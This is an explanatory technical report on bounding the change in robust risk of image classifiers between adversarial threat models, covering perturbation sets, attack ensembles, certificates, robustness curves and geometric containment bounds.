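# Bounding the change in robust risk between threat models, and how tight the bounds are

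## Threat models, robust risk and the gap between them

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary photographs, but small, deliberate changes to a picture, often imperceptible to people, can make them misclassify it. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Measuring how well a network withstands them requires a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make. A network can do well under the threat model its developers considered and badly under another. Bounds on the change in robust risk are meant to limit how much worse or better the network can do under the second threat model than under the first. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, though the definitions apply to any kind of input.

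### Classifiers and losses

A classifier $f$ takes an input $x$ (for a picture, the list of its pixel values) and returns one number per class, called a logit. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ compares this output with the true class $y$. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Training needs a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, which converts the logits into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the true class. If an attack pushes that probability from 0.9 down to 0.6, cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.51, but the prediction stays correct. A gap in loss therefore does not translate directly into a gap in accuracy.

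Many bounds also rely on Lipschitz continuity. A function $g$ is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|g(a)-g(b)| \le L\,\|a-b\|$ for all $a$ and $b$, meaning that its output moves at most $L$ times as far as its input. Cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the logits, with constant $\sqrt{2}$ for Euclidean distance, so an attack that barely moves the logits barely changes the loss. The 0-1 loss is not Lipschitz, because it jumps when a wrong class overtakes the right one. It is at most 1, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit, as Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) point out in a footnote in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. Their theorem assumes that the loss is Lipschitz and has an upper limit, so it matters which loss a given bound covers.

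### Perturbation sets in common use

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) defines a threat model as a function $N$ that maps each input $x$ to a set $N(x)$ of inputs the attacker may substitute for it. The set always contains $x$ itself, so an attacker can always do at least as well as by leaving the input unchanged.

Most threat models combine a distance with a budget $\varepsilon$, and $N(x)$ is then everything within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Three distances dominate:

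- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single number. The usual budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0–255 brightness scale, for every number at once.
- The $\ell_2$ distance is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, usually with a budget of 0.5.
- The $\ell_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute changes. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a budget of 12.

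*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses the first two budgets for its public ranking of robust networks. Researchers chose them so that the true class should stay the same under any allowed change. The two budgets define sets of quite different shapes. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows, produces a change of Euclidean length $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the $\ell_2$ budget. The $\ell_2$ budget, however, lets an attacker change one number by 0.5, about 127 brightness steps, if all the others stay the same.

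These distances track human perception poorly. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large $\ell_2$ distance, although a viewer sees the same picture. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) uses this observation to build an attack called StAdv. It gives each pixel of the new picture a small displacement and fills it with the colour at the displaced spot in the original. A penalty keeps neighbouring displacements similar, so that the picture bends smoothly. The original attack weights this penalty by 0.05 and trades it off against fooling the network, so the attack does not define a set of allowed pictures. Dai and colleagues (2025) treat StAdv as a threat model with a budget of 0.05, the form needed to compare robust risks.

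*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv (ReColor for short), an attack that changes a picture's colours. It applies one colour map to the whole picture, so two pixels that matched before still match afterwards. The attack limits how far any colour may move and how differently the map may treat similar colours. Because the change is uniform, it can be fairly large before a person notices. The usual budget is 0.06.

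A more ambitious option is to measure visual similarity itself. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did so with LPIPS, which passes both pictures through a neural network, normalises the activations in its layers, and takes the Euclidean distance between the results. They found that LPIPS agreed well with human judgements across several kinds of attack. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, object that all such distances rely on networks that attackers can also fool.

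### Robust risk and the robustness gap

The robust risk of a classifier is its expected worst loss over the allowed perturbations:

$$R_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)\Big].$$

Under 0-1 loss, robust risk is the share of inputs that the network misclassifies under some allowed perturbation, and robust accuracy is one minus that share. When the threat model limits perturbations by distance, an input counts as robust if the smallest change that makes the network err exceeds the budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this criterion to compute robust accuracy at every budget at once. Plotting robust risk against the budget gives the robustness curve. The curves of two networks can cross, so the network with the lower robust risk at one budget may have the higher risk at another.

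Now take two threat models. The source, $S$, is the one for which robustness is known, often because developers trained the network against it. The target, $T$, is the one to which somebody wants to carry the claim over. For one fixed network, the robustness gap is

$$R_T(f) - R_S(f).$$

A positive gap means that the target threat model is harder. Under 0-1 loss, the gap equals the share of inputs that only the target attacker can break minus the share that only the source attacker can break. Most inputs cancel out because both attackers succeed on them or both fail.

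Suppose that, for ten inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, the smallest changes that cause an error are the following, with the $\ell_\infty$ column in units of 1/255. The network gets input 1 wrong without any change.

| Input | Smallest $\ell_2$ change | Smallest $\ell_\infty$ change (× 1/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 10 |
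| 7 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 12 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15 |

Let the source threat model be $\ell_2$ with budget 0.5. Inputs 1 to 4 fall within this budget, so the source risk is 0.4 and the robust accuracy is 60%.

If the target is $\ell_2$ with budget 0.25, only inputs 1 and 2 can be attacked successfully, and the gap is −0.2. The target set here lies inside the source set, and the maximum loss over a subset cannot be larger. The target risk therefore cannot exceed the source risk, so the gap cannot be positive for any network or any loss. Dai and colleagues (2022) call this case learning with a foreseen adversary.

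With a target budget of 1.0, the containment is reversed. Attacks succeed on inputs 1 to 8, so the risk is 0.8 and the gap is +0.4. Containment in this direction means the gap cannot be negative, but does not by itself limit its size. When both budgets use the same distance, the gap is the share of inputs whose smallest change lies between the two budgets, here inputs 5 to 8.

The last target is $\ell_\infty$ with budget 8/255. The lengths worked out above show that neither set contains the other. The network fails on inputs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, so the risk is 0.5 and the gap is +0.1. The attacker has gained inputs 5 and 7 and lost input 3. If the $\ell_\infty$ budget is halved to 4/255, neither set contains the other still, but the network fails only on inputs 1 and 2, and the gap becomes −0.2. When the sets only overlap, the sign of the gap depends on the network and the data.

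The table also gives the union accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every attack in a list. The network misclassifies six inputs under at least one of $\ell_2$ at 0.5 and $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255, so the union accuracy is 40%, lower than the 60% and 50% for the two attacks separately. Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest accuracy under any single attack in the list. Taking the union also helps when neither of the sets $S$ and $T$ contains the other. Since $R_T \le R_{S \cup T}$, an upper bound on the gap from $S$ to the union also bounds the gap from $S$ to $T$ from above.

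An attacker who may mix methods can reach inputs outside the union of the separate threat models. Laidlaw and Feizi proved that brightening or darkening a grey picture and then adding small noise reaches pictures that neither step reaches alone, unless the picture is very dark. These extra inputs do not necessarily cause extra errors. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers who split their budget between two methods. Against a linear classifier, splitting it between two kinds of $\ell_p$ noise gains nothing over picking the better kind for each input, but splitting it between $\ell_\infty$ noise and small rotations or shifts can gain something.

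### How large the gap can be

Measured gaps cover almost the whole range the definitions permit. Dai and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 images perturbed within the $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 82.8% on clean images and 47.5% under the source attack. When the attacker could choose between the source attack and StAdv, accuracy fell to 4.4%, a gap of 43 percentage points. With ReColor in place of StAdv, accuracy stayed at 47.5%.

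These figures come from running attacks, which can miss errors, but they make a useful yardstick. Robust risk cannot exceed 1 under 0-1 loss, and it cannot fall below the ordinary error rate $R_0$, because $x$ belongs to its own set. Hence, for any target at all,

$$R_0(f) - R_S(f) \;\le\; R_T(f) - R_S(f) \;\le\; 1 - R_S(f).$$

This network's robust risk can rise by at most 47.5 points, its entire source accuracy. Adding StAdv raised it by about nine tenths of that limit, while adding ReColor did not raise it. An upper bound below 43 points for ReColor would therefore have to use something that distinguishes the two targets, such as the shape of their sets or how far each attack moves the network's outputs.

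The gap can be positive or negative when neither set contains the other. In the same study, a ResNet-50 trained against LPIPS attacks reached 38.8% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255, 44.3% under $\ell_2$ at 1.0, 60.8% under ReColor and 5.8% under StAdv. With $\ell_\infty$ as the source, the gaps to the other three attacks, in that order, are −5.5, −22 and +33 points. On the harder CIFAR-100 dataset, *TaFD* (2026) reports that RAMP, a method that trains against several $\ell_p$ distances together, still had much lower accuracy under StAdv (5.4%) than under an $\ell_\infty$ attack (24.0%) or an $\ell_2$ attack (38.6%).

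Containment between realistic threat models is often only approximate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the $\ell_p$ and spatial sets as nearly contained in the perceptual one. Part of their evidence is that, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their LPIPS attack succeeded on the images that the $\ell_2$ and StAdv attacks succeeded on, and on others. This shows that the network they attacked has a higher robust risk under the perceptual threat model, but it doesn't establish containment of the sets, so another network could behave differently.

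### The threat-model part and the sampling part

In practice developers do not know the source risk exactly. They know the average worst loss on $m$ training examples, $\hat{R}_S(f)$, and they care about the target risk on the whole population. Dai and colleagues (2022) split the distance between the two:

$$R_T(f) - \hat{R}_S(f) = \underbrace{R_T(f) - R_S(f)}_{\text{threat-model part}} + \underbrace{R_S(f) - \hat{R}_S(f)}_{\text{sampling part}}.$$

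The sampling part exists even when the attacker behaves exactly as expected, because a network can fit its training examples better than new ones. It has its own literature, including *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), which uses the training data to derive upper and lower bounds on the risk. These bounds converge as the number of examples grows. A held-out test set mostly removes the problem. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point.

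More data does not shrink the threat-model part in this way, because that part is the difference between two population risks of one fixed network. Extra examples only make the estimate of it more precise. From here on, this report is about the threat-model part.

### When a bound is needed

If the target threat model is known and strong attacks exist for it, it makes sense to estimate the gap by running them and subtracting one robust risk from the other. This is usually far more informative than a theorem. Dai and colleagues (2022) concede that their bounds "can be quite loose" and may poorly predict the loss under an unforeseen attack.

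A bound is useful when measurement is unavailable or insufficient. The target threat model may be unknown when a network is deployed. Dai and colleagues (2025) describe an organisation that deploys a network hardened against $\ell_p$ attacks and later learns that a research group has published a spatial attack. In other cases the target is known but there is no reliable attack for it. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy exactly for $\ell_p$ balls is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. In practice people therefore rely on search methods, which can miss adversarial examples. Some uses also require a guarantee, which failed attacks cannot provide. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction, gives that guarantee for the threat model it covers, and a bound on the gap could extend it to another.

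Even a bound for an unknown target needs some information about that target. Dai and colleagues (2022) define generalisation to unforeseen attacks so that the permitted increase in risk depends on $T$ and may be infinite, since an attacker with no limits can replace the image entirely. If nothing is known about the target, the only upper bound on the increase under 0-1 loss is $1 - R_S(f)$.

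## Measuring the gap on a trained network

Anyone who has the network, the target threat model and a working attack for it can measure the gap. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, and a certificate proves that it is safe. For many inputs neither is available, so the honest result is usually an interval rather than a single number. Under 0-1 loss, the procedure is:

1. Fix the network and the test inputs, and use the same ones for both threat models.
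2. Attack every input under the source and under the target. The shares of inputs that end up misclassified are the attack estimates, $a_S$ and $a_T$.
3. Run a verifier, which is a program that searches for certificates, under each threat model that has one. The shares of inputs left without a certificate are the certified errors, $c_S$ and $c_T$. If there is no verifier, the certified error is 1.
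4. Combine the four numbers into an interval.

Attacks miss some adversarial examples, and verifiers fail on some inputs that are in fact safe. On the chosen inputs, therefore, $a_S \le R_S \le c_S$ and $a_T \le R_T \le c_T$. The gap is smallest if the target risk sits at the bottom of its range and the source risk at the top, and largest in the opposite case:

$$a_T - c_S \;\le\; R_T - R_S \;\le\; c_T - a_S.$$

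Suppose attacks break a share $a_S = 0.50$ of the inputs under the source and $a_T = 0.65$ under the target, while the verifier leaves $c_S = 0.60$ and $c_T = 0.95$ uncertified. The gap then lies between $0.65 - 0.60 = 0.05$ and $0.95 - 0.50 = 0.45$. The difference between the two attack estimates, here 0.15, always falls inside the interval, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the gap, which could be as small as 0.05 or as large as 0.45. The width of the interval, 0.40, is the sum of the undecided shares, 0.10 under the source and 0.30 under the target.

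Showing that the target is harder requires attacks on the target and certificates for the source. Without source certificates, $c_S = 1$ and the lower end of the interval cannot be positive, however many inputs the target attack breaks. Showing that little robustness is lost requires certificates for the target, which are usually the hardest of the four to get.

If the source set lies inside the target set, counting input by input can raise the lower bound on the gap. Every input with a source certificate and a successful target attack adds to the gap, and no input can subtract from it. In the example, the share of inputs with both is between 0.05 and 0.15, depending on how much the certified and attacked groups overlap.

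### When one attack is weaker than the other

Let $m_S$ and $m_T$ be the shares of inputs that are vulnerable but survive the attack. Then

$$a_T - a_S = (R_T - R_S) + m_S - m_T.$$

A weak source attack makes the gap look larger than it is, and a weak target attack makes it look smaller. The errors cancel if both attacks miss the same number of inputs, but checking this requires knowing the true risks.

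The errors can be very large. Most attacks on neural networks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly changes the input in the direction that raises the loss fastest and moves the result back into the allowed set after each step. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran an improved version on a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network kept 89.48% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy as its loss, but none when it used a different loss. Someone who used the first attack for the source threat model and the second for the target would report a gap of 89 points even if the two were identical.

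The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the network becomes more confident. When the probability on the true class is close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all logits by 1,000 leaves every prediction unchanged but can cause this failure. On another CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that almost all entries of the gradient were zero and that dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective. Their replacement loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the margin between the true class and the best wrong class by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, so that the scale cancels.

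Their ensemble, AutoAttack, is now the standard test for $\ell_p$ threat models. It combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps. Auto-PGD begins with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at a chosen wrong class, run once for each of the nine likeliest wrong classes.
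- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses no gradients.

An input counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. Combining them matters because each performs badly on some networks. Over 49 published networks, the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points behind the best of the four, but the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim that it finds the worst case.

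The strong attack ensemble was designed for $\ell_p$ distances, so measurements of the gap from $\ell_\infty$ to StAdv often use it for the source risk but only a single attack for the target risk. This probably underestimates the target risk, and therefore the gap.

### How much certificates narrow the interval

The simplest way to get a certificate is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the range of values that each layer of the network can take. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a toy example with two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the output $2 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. The sum lies between −2 and 2 and the maximum between 0 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This proves that the output is never negative. For a classifier, the verifier checks that the true class's lowest possible logit exceeds the highest possible logit of every other class.

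The ranges get looser with every layer, because IBP ignores how the values depend on each other. Stronger verifiers split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. They can eventually determine whether each input is robust, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In practice, whether certificates are useful depends mostly on the training method. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which produces networks that verifiers can analyse in practice. Networks from adversarial training, which minimises the loss on the examples that an attack finds, are usually too hard to verify.

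Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, applied both kinds of training to the same seven-layer architecture. They first trained a teacher network adversarially, then trained a student to imitate the teacher's outputs while keeping its own IBP bounds tight. The table combines their results with those of Mao and colleagues, all for CIFAR-10 and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The source is the unperturbed image, for which the risk on the test set is known exactly, so the lower end of the range in the last column is clean accuracy minus attack accuracy, and the upper end is clean accuracy minus certified accuracy.

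| Network | Budget | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Gap from clean images (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (Mao and colleagues) | 8/255 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 | 13.0 to 13.2 |
| Student (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 17.0 to 17.9 |
| Adversarially trained teacher (Melis and colleagues) | 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | ≈ 0 | 31.6 to 73.6 |
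| MTL-IBP, a mix of IBP and PGD (Mao and colleagues) | 2/255 | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 11.1 to 14.4 |
| CC-DIST, which imitates a teacher's features (Melis and colleagues) | 2/255 | 81.04 | 69.97 | 59.80 | 11.1 to 21.2 |

The measurement is nearly exact for the student, but the upper end for the teacher doesn't rule out a loss of all its accuracy. The teacher is still more accurate, both on clean images and under attack. Certified training makes the gap easier to measure, but in this case it lowers clean accuracy by almost 20 points.

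The "≈ 0" for the teacher is uncertain. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each image and certified none of the first ten. If those ten are a fair sample, the certified share could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The result also depends on this verifier and time limit, and many of the images may well be safe even though they were not certified.

Certificates are even scarcer when they must cover two threat models. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (Croce and Hein, 2019) gives lower and upper bounds on the robust risk for a union of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were 63.8% and 64.6% for a network trained to keep its decision boundaries away from the data in both $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ distance, and 52.5% and 100% for a network trained only against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The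 budgets were small (2 for $\ell_1$, 0.1 for $\ell_2$ and 2/255 for $\ell_\infty$), and the first network misclassified 47% of clean images.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) reports that a network trained for $\ell_\infty$ certificates at 8/255 had a certified accuracy of only 6.0% under $\ell_2$ at 0.5. With $\ell_2$ as the target, $c_T$ is therefore 0.94, and the upper end of the interval is barely better than it would be with no verifier. A network trained for $\ell_2$ certificates had zero certified accuracy under $\ell_\infty$. Certificates can sometimes be converted from one norm to another using the geometry of the two sets, as *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) does from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ at 2/255.

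### Sampling error with paired inputs

So far the interval describes only the test inputs. To say something about the population they came from, one has to add sampling error. Because both attacks ran on the same inputs, the right calculation uses the difference on each input: +1 if only the target attack succeeds, −1 if only the source attack succeeds, and 0 otherwise. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the shares of inputs scoring +1 and −1, the attack difference is $p_+ - p_-$ and its standard error on $n$ inputs is

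$$\sqrt{\frac{p_+ + p_- - (p_+ - p_-)^2}{n}}.$$

In the 10,000-image example above, suppose that neither set contains the other, and that only the target attack succeeds on 1,800 images and only the source attack succeeds on 300. The difference is 0.15, and its standard error is $\sqrt{(0.21 - 0.0225)/10{,}000} \approx 0.0043$, or 0.43 percentage points. Treating the two attack estimates as if they came from separate samples would give a standard error of 0.69 points. Pairing reduces the standard error because images on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, add nothing to the difference.

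The same formula works for each end of the interval. For the lower end, an input scores +1 if the target attack succeeds and the input has a source certificate, and −1 if the target attack fails and the input has no source certificate. Suppose these groups contain 1,200 and 700 images. The lower end is then 0.05, again with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. Subtracting about two standard errors leaves 0.041, which is still positive, so the evidence that the target is harder holds after allowing for sampling error.

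With 10,000 images, sampling error is tiny compared with the interval's width of 40 points, so testing more images would not make the interval much narrower. Sampling error matters more for compute-intensive evaluations that use fewer images. On 1,000 images with the same proportions, the standard error is 1.4 points.

Results should be subtracted only if they were computed on the same images. For the union of budgets above, Croce and Hein computed the clean error on the whole test set but the two bounds on its first 1,000 images. The clean error and the bounds differ by roughly 17 points, but this comparison lacks the benefit of pairing.

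### The robustness curve

When source and target use the same distance with different budgets, one robustness curve covers every such pair. Write $r(x)$ for the smallest change that makes the network err on $x$. The curve is the cumulative distribution of $r(x)$, that is, of distances to the decision boundary, with inputs the network already gets wrong at zero. As in the ten-input example, a larger budget costs exactly the inputs in between:

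$$R(\varepsilon_2) - R(\varepsilon_1) = \Pr\big(\varepsilon_1 < r(x) \le \varepsilon_2\big).$$

Where the curve is steep, a small error in the assumed budget is expensive. Where it is flat, a larger budget costs little.

An attack gives a distance $d(x)$ that is at least the true distance $r(x)$, so a risk curve drawn from attacks lies on or below the true curve. The measured gap between two budgets $\varepsilon_1 < \varepsilon_2$ can still be too large or too small. If $r(x)$ is below $\varepsilon_1$ but the attack only finds an error between the two budgets, the measured gap wrongly includes $x$. If $r(x)$ lies between the budgets but the attack finds no error below $\varepsilon_2$, the measured gap wrongly leaves out $x$.

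In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed these curves and asked how they depend on the choice of distance. For a linear classifier, changing from one $\ell_p$ distance to another only rescales the budget axis, so a gap between two norms is just a gap between two budgets. For example, if all 3,072 weights of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier had equal magnitude, $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255 would be equivalent to $\ell_2$ at 1.74.

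This is not true when the boundary is curved. Göpfert and colleagues placed points around a parabola, each at $\ell_2$ distance 1 from it. The $\ell_2$ curve jumps from zero to one at a budget of 1, while the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ curves rise in several steps. The whole curve for one distance therefore does not determine the curve for another.

### Why one budget is not enough

A year later, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, argued that researchers should report whole curves. Of 22 papers on robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. Risse et al. proved that a comparison between classifiers at some budgets may not hold at others. For any two disjoint finite sets of positive budgets, there are a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that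 the first has the lower robust risk at every budget in one set and the second has the lower robust risk at every budget in the other.

The proof places two decision thresholds far apart on a line, with none of the data between them and all of it correctly classified by both. Each data point is near one threshold and too far from the other to be pushed across it. The proof then puts probability at chosen distances, alternating between the thresholds. As the budget grows, the two classifiers' error totals might be 1–0, 1–2, 3–2, 3–4 and so on, so the classifier with more errors changes at every step. Real data may not behave this way, but the theorem rules out any general inference from a few budgets to the rest.

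Curves of real networks do cross. Risse and colleagues tested small CIFAR-10 networks under $\ell_\infty$ attacks and found these robust risks (the last column follows by subtraction):

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Gap from 1/255 to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Certified (Wong and Kolter's method) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
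| Margin regularisation plus adversarial | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Margin regularisation for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

Adversarial training gives the best network at 1/255 and the worst of the four robustly trained ones at 8/255. The certified method already does better than adversarial training at 4/255. A small gap indicates robustness only if the source risk is also low. The standard network's risk (first row) rises by only 0.01 from 4/255 to 8/255, because almost none of its predictions are still correct at 4/255.

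These estimates come from PGD attacks with default settings, which can only understate the risks, so they do not prove the ranking at any of the three budgets. But the adversarial and certified methods differ by 19 points at 8/255. To reverse that order, PGD would have to understate the risk of the network with the lower estimate by over 19 points more than it understates the other's.

Risse and colleagues also noticed that the curves of two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and one on pictures of clothing, changed slope at about the budget used in training. They suggest that training may have moved decision boundaries only just past that budget. If so, even a slightly larger target budget would open a noticeable gap.

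How far to extend the curve depends on the data. The closest pair found among CIFAR-10 images from different classes was 0.27 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. With a budget of half that distance, about 34/255, both images can be altered into the same image, so no classifier can be robust on both. The usual budget of 8/255 is well below this.

### Attack ensembles for whole curves

By 2026, better attacks had made it practical to measure complete curves on large networks. Scionis and colleagues use seven minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that causes an error and so give a distance for each image. The attacks cover $\ell_0$ (the number of changed values), $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. For each image, the team keeps the smallest distance that any attack finds, and calls the resulting curve the attack frontier.

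Running the whole pool takes a lot of compute, so they look for ensembles that need less and still come close to the frontier. An ensemble's score is the area it removes from under the accuracy curve, as a fraction of the area the full pool removes. A greedy procedure starts with no attacks and, at each step, gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average score most per query. A query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The procedure produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before.

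They chose the ensembles on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 or ImageNet images for each. The largest ensemble removed an average of 98.9% of the frontier's area under $\ell_1$ and 99.6% under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$. To measure AutoAttack on the same scale, they ran it at ten budgets and joined the points. The largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 networks under $\ell_1$, on 12 under $\ell_2$ and on 10 under $\ell_\infty$.

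At the standard budgets, which suit AutoAttack best, the results are more mixed. The ensemble found a robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average under $\ell_2$ and 0.6 points lower under $\ell_1$, but 0.2 points higher under $\ell_\infty$. Such differences change the measured gap between norms. One ImageNet network, trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, kept 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 and 20.3% at $\ell_2$ 3.0, a gap of 33.6 points. The new ensemble did no better under $\ell_\infty$ but lowered the accuracy under $\ell_2$, the target threat model, to 15.5%. Using the stronger result for each norm, the gap is 38.4 points, 4.8 more than AutoAttack alone gives.

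The new curves also confirm that rankings depend on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues re-ranked the networks with AutoAttack at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under $\ell_2$, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two under $\ell_\infty$. However, they observed only one pair of networks that changed order beyond the standard budget under $\ell_\infty$, so such changes seem to be rare.

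The frontier is still an estimate, based on the strongest results from seven attacks. All seven follow gradients, so a network with masked gradients could look safer than it is. AutoAttack's Square Attack does not use gradients, so there is good reason to run both ensembles and keep the worse result for each image. Neither ensemble supplies the certified errors $c_S$ and $c_T$, and without them even a very accurate attack curve does not prove an upper or lower bound on the gap.

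## Bounds from the geometry of the perturbation sets

Some bounds on the gap follow from the shapes of the perturbation sets alone, or from the shapes and a few already measured risks, so they need neither an attack nor a verifier for the target threat model. These bounds don't depend on the network's internals, so they hold for every classifier, including very odd ones, which makes most of them loose for trained networks.

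### Containment

If $S(x) \subseteq T(x)$ for every input, then $R_S \le R_T$, as in the ten-input example with two budgets for the same distance. When the distances differ, one has to find the largest ball of one kind that fits inside a ball of the other kind. For a change $\delta$ to $d$ numbers,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

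The $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ lengths coincide when $\delta$ changes a single number. They lie furthest apart when $\delta$ changes every number by the same amount. Göpfert and colleagues use these inequalities to order robustness curves. For $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ the result is

$$R_\infty\big(\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}\big) \;\le\; R_2(\varepsilon) \;\le\; R_\infty(\varepsilon).$$

CIFAR-10 has $d = 3072$, so $\sqrt{d} \approx 55.4$. The table gives the largest ball of each kind that fits inside each of the usual threat models.

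| Robust at | Implied $\ell_1$ budget | Implied $\ell_2$ budget | Implied $\ell_\infty$ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$, 12 | 12 | 0.217 | 1.0/255 |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

Robustness at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 guarantees $\ell_2$ robustness only up to 0.031. An attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget can change one of the image's 3,072 values by eight brightness steps only if the other 3,071 stay the same.

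The usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 is sixteen times larger. The smallest $\ell_\infty$ ball that encloses it also has radius 0.5, so containment gives a useful bound only if the network withstands $\ell_\infty$ changes of 0.5. No useful classifier can do that, because changing each pixel value by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform mid-grey, which the classifier can get right for only one of the ten classes. If the classes are equally common, $R_\infty(0.5)$ is at least 0.9, so as an upper bound on $R_2(0.5)$ it is hardly better than the trivial bound of 1.

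The guarantee of 0.031 is nevertheless tight, meaning that no larger guarantee holds for all classifiers. A classifier could depend on only one of the 3,072 numbers and change its decision when that number moves by 0.032. It would withstand every $\ell_\infty$ change of 8/255 but fail at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.032.

Trained networks depend on many pixels at once and behave quite differently. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255 had an accuracy of 48.1% under $\ell_\infty$ at 8/255, 59.8% under $\ell_2$ at 0.5 and 7.7% under $\ell_1$ at 12. With $\ell_\infty$ as the source, the measured gap in robust risk is −11.7 points for the $\ell_2$ target and +40.4 points for the $\ell_1$ target. Containment gives a practically useless upper bound for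 both targets, so it could not have been used to predict which one was dangerous.

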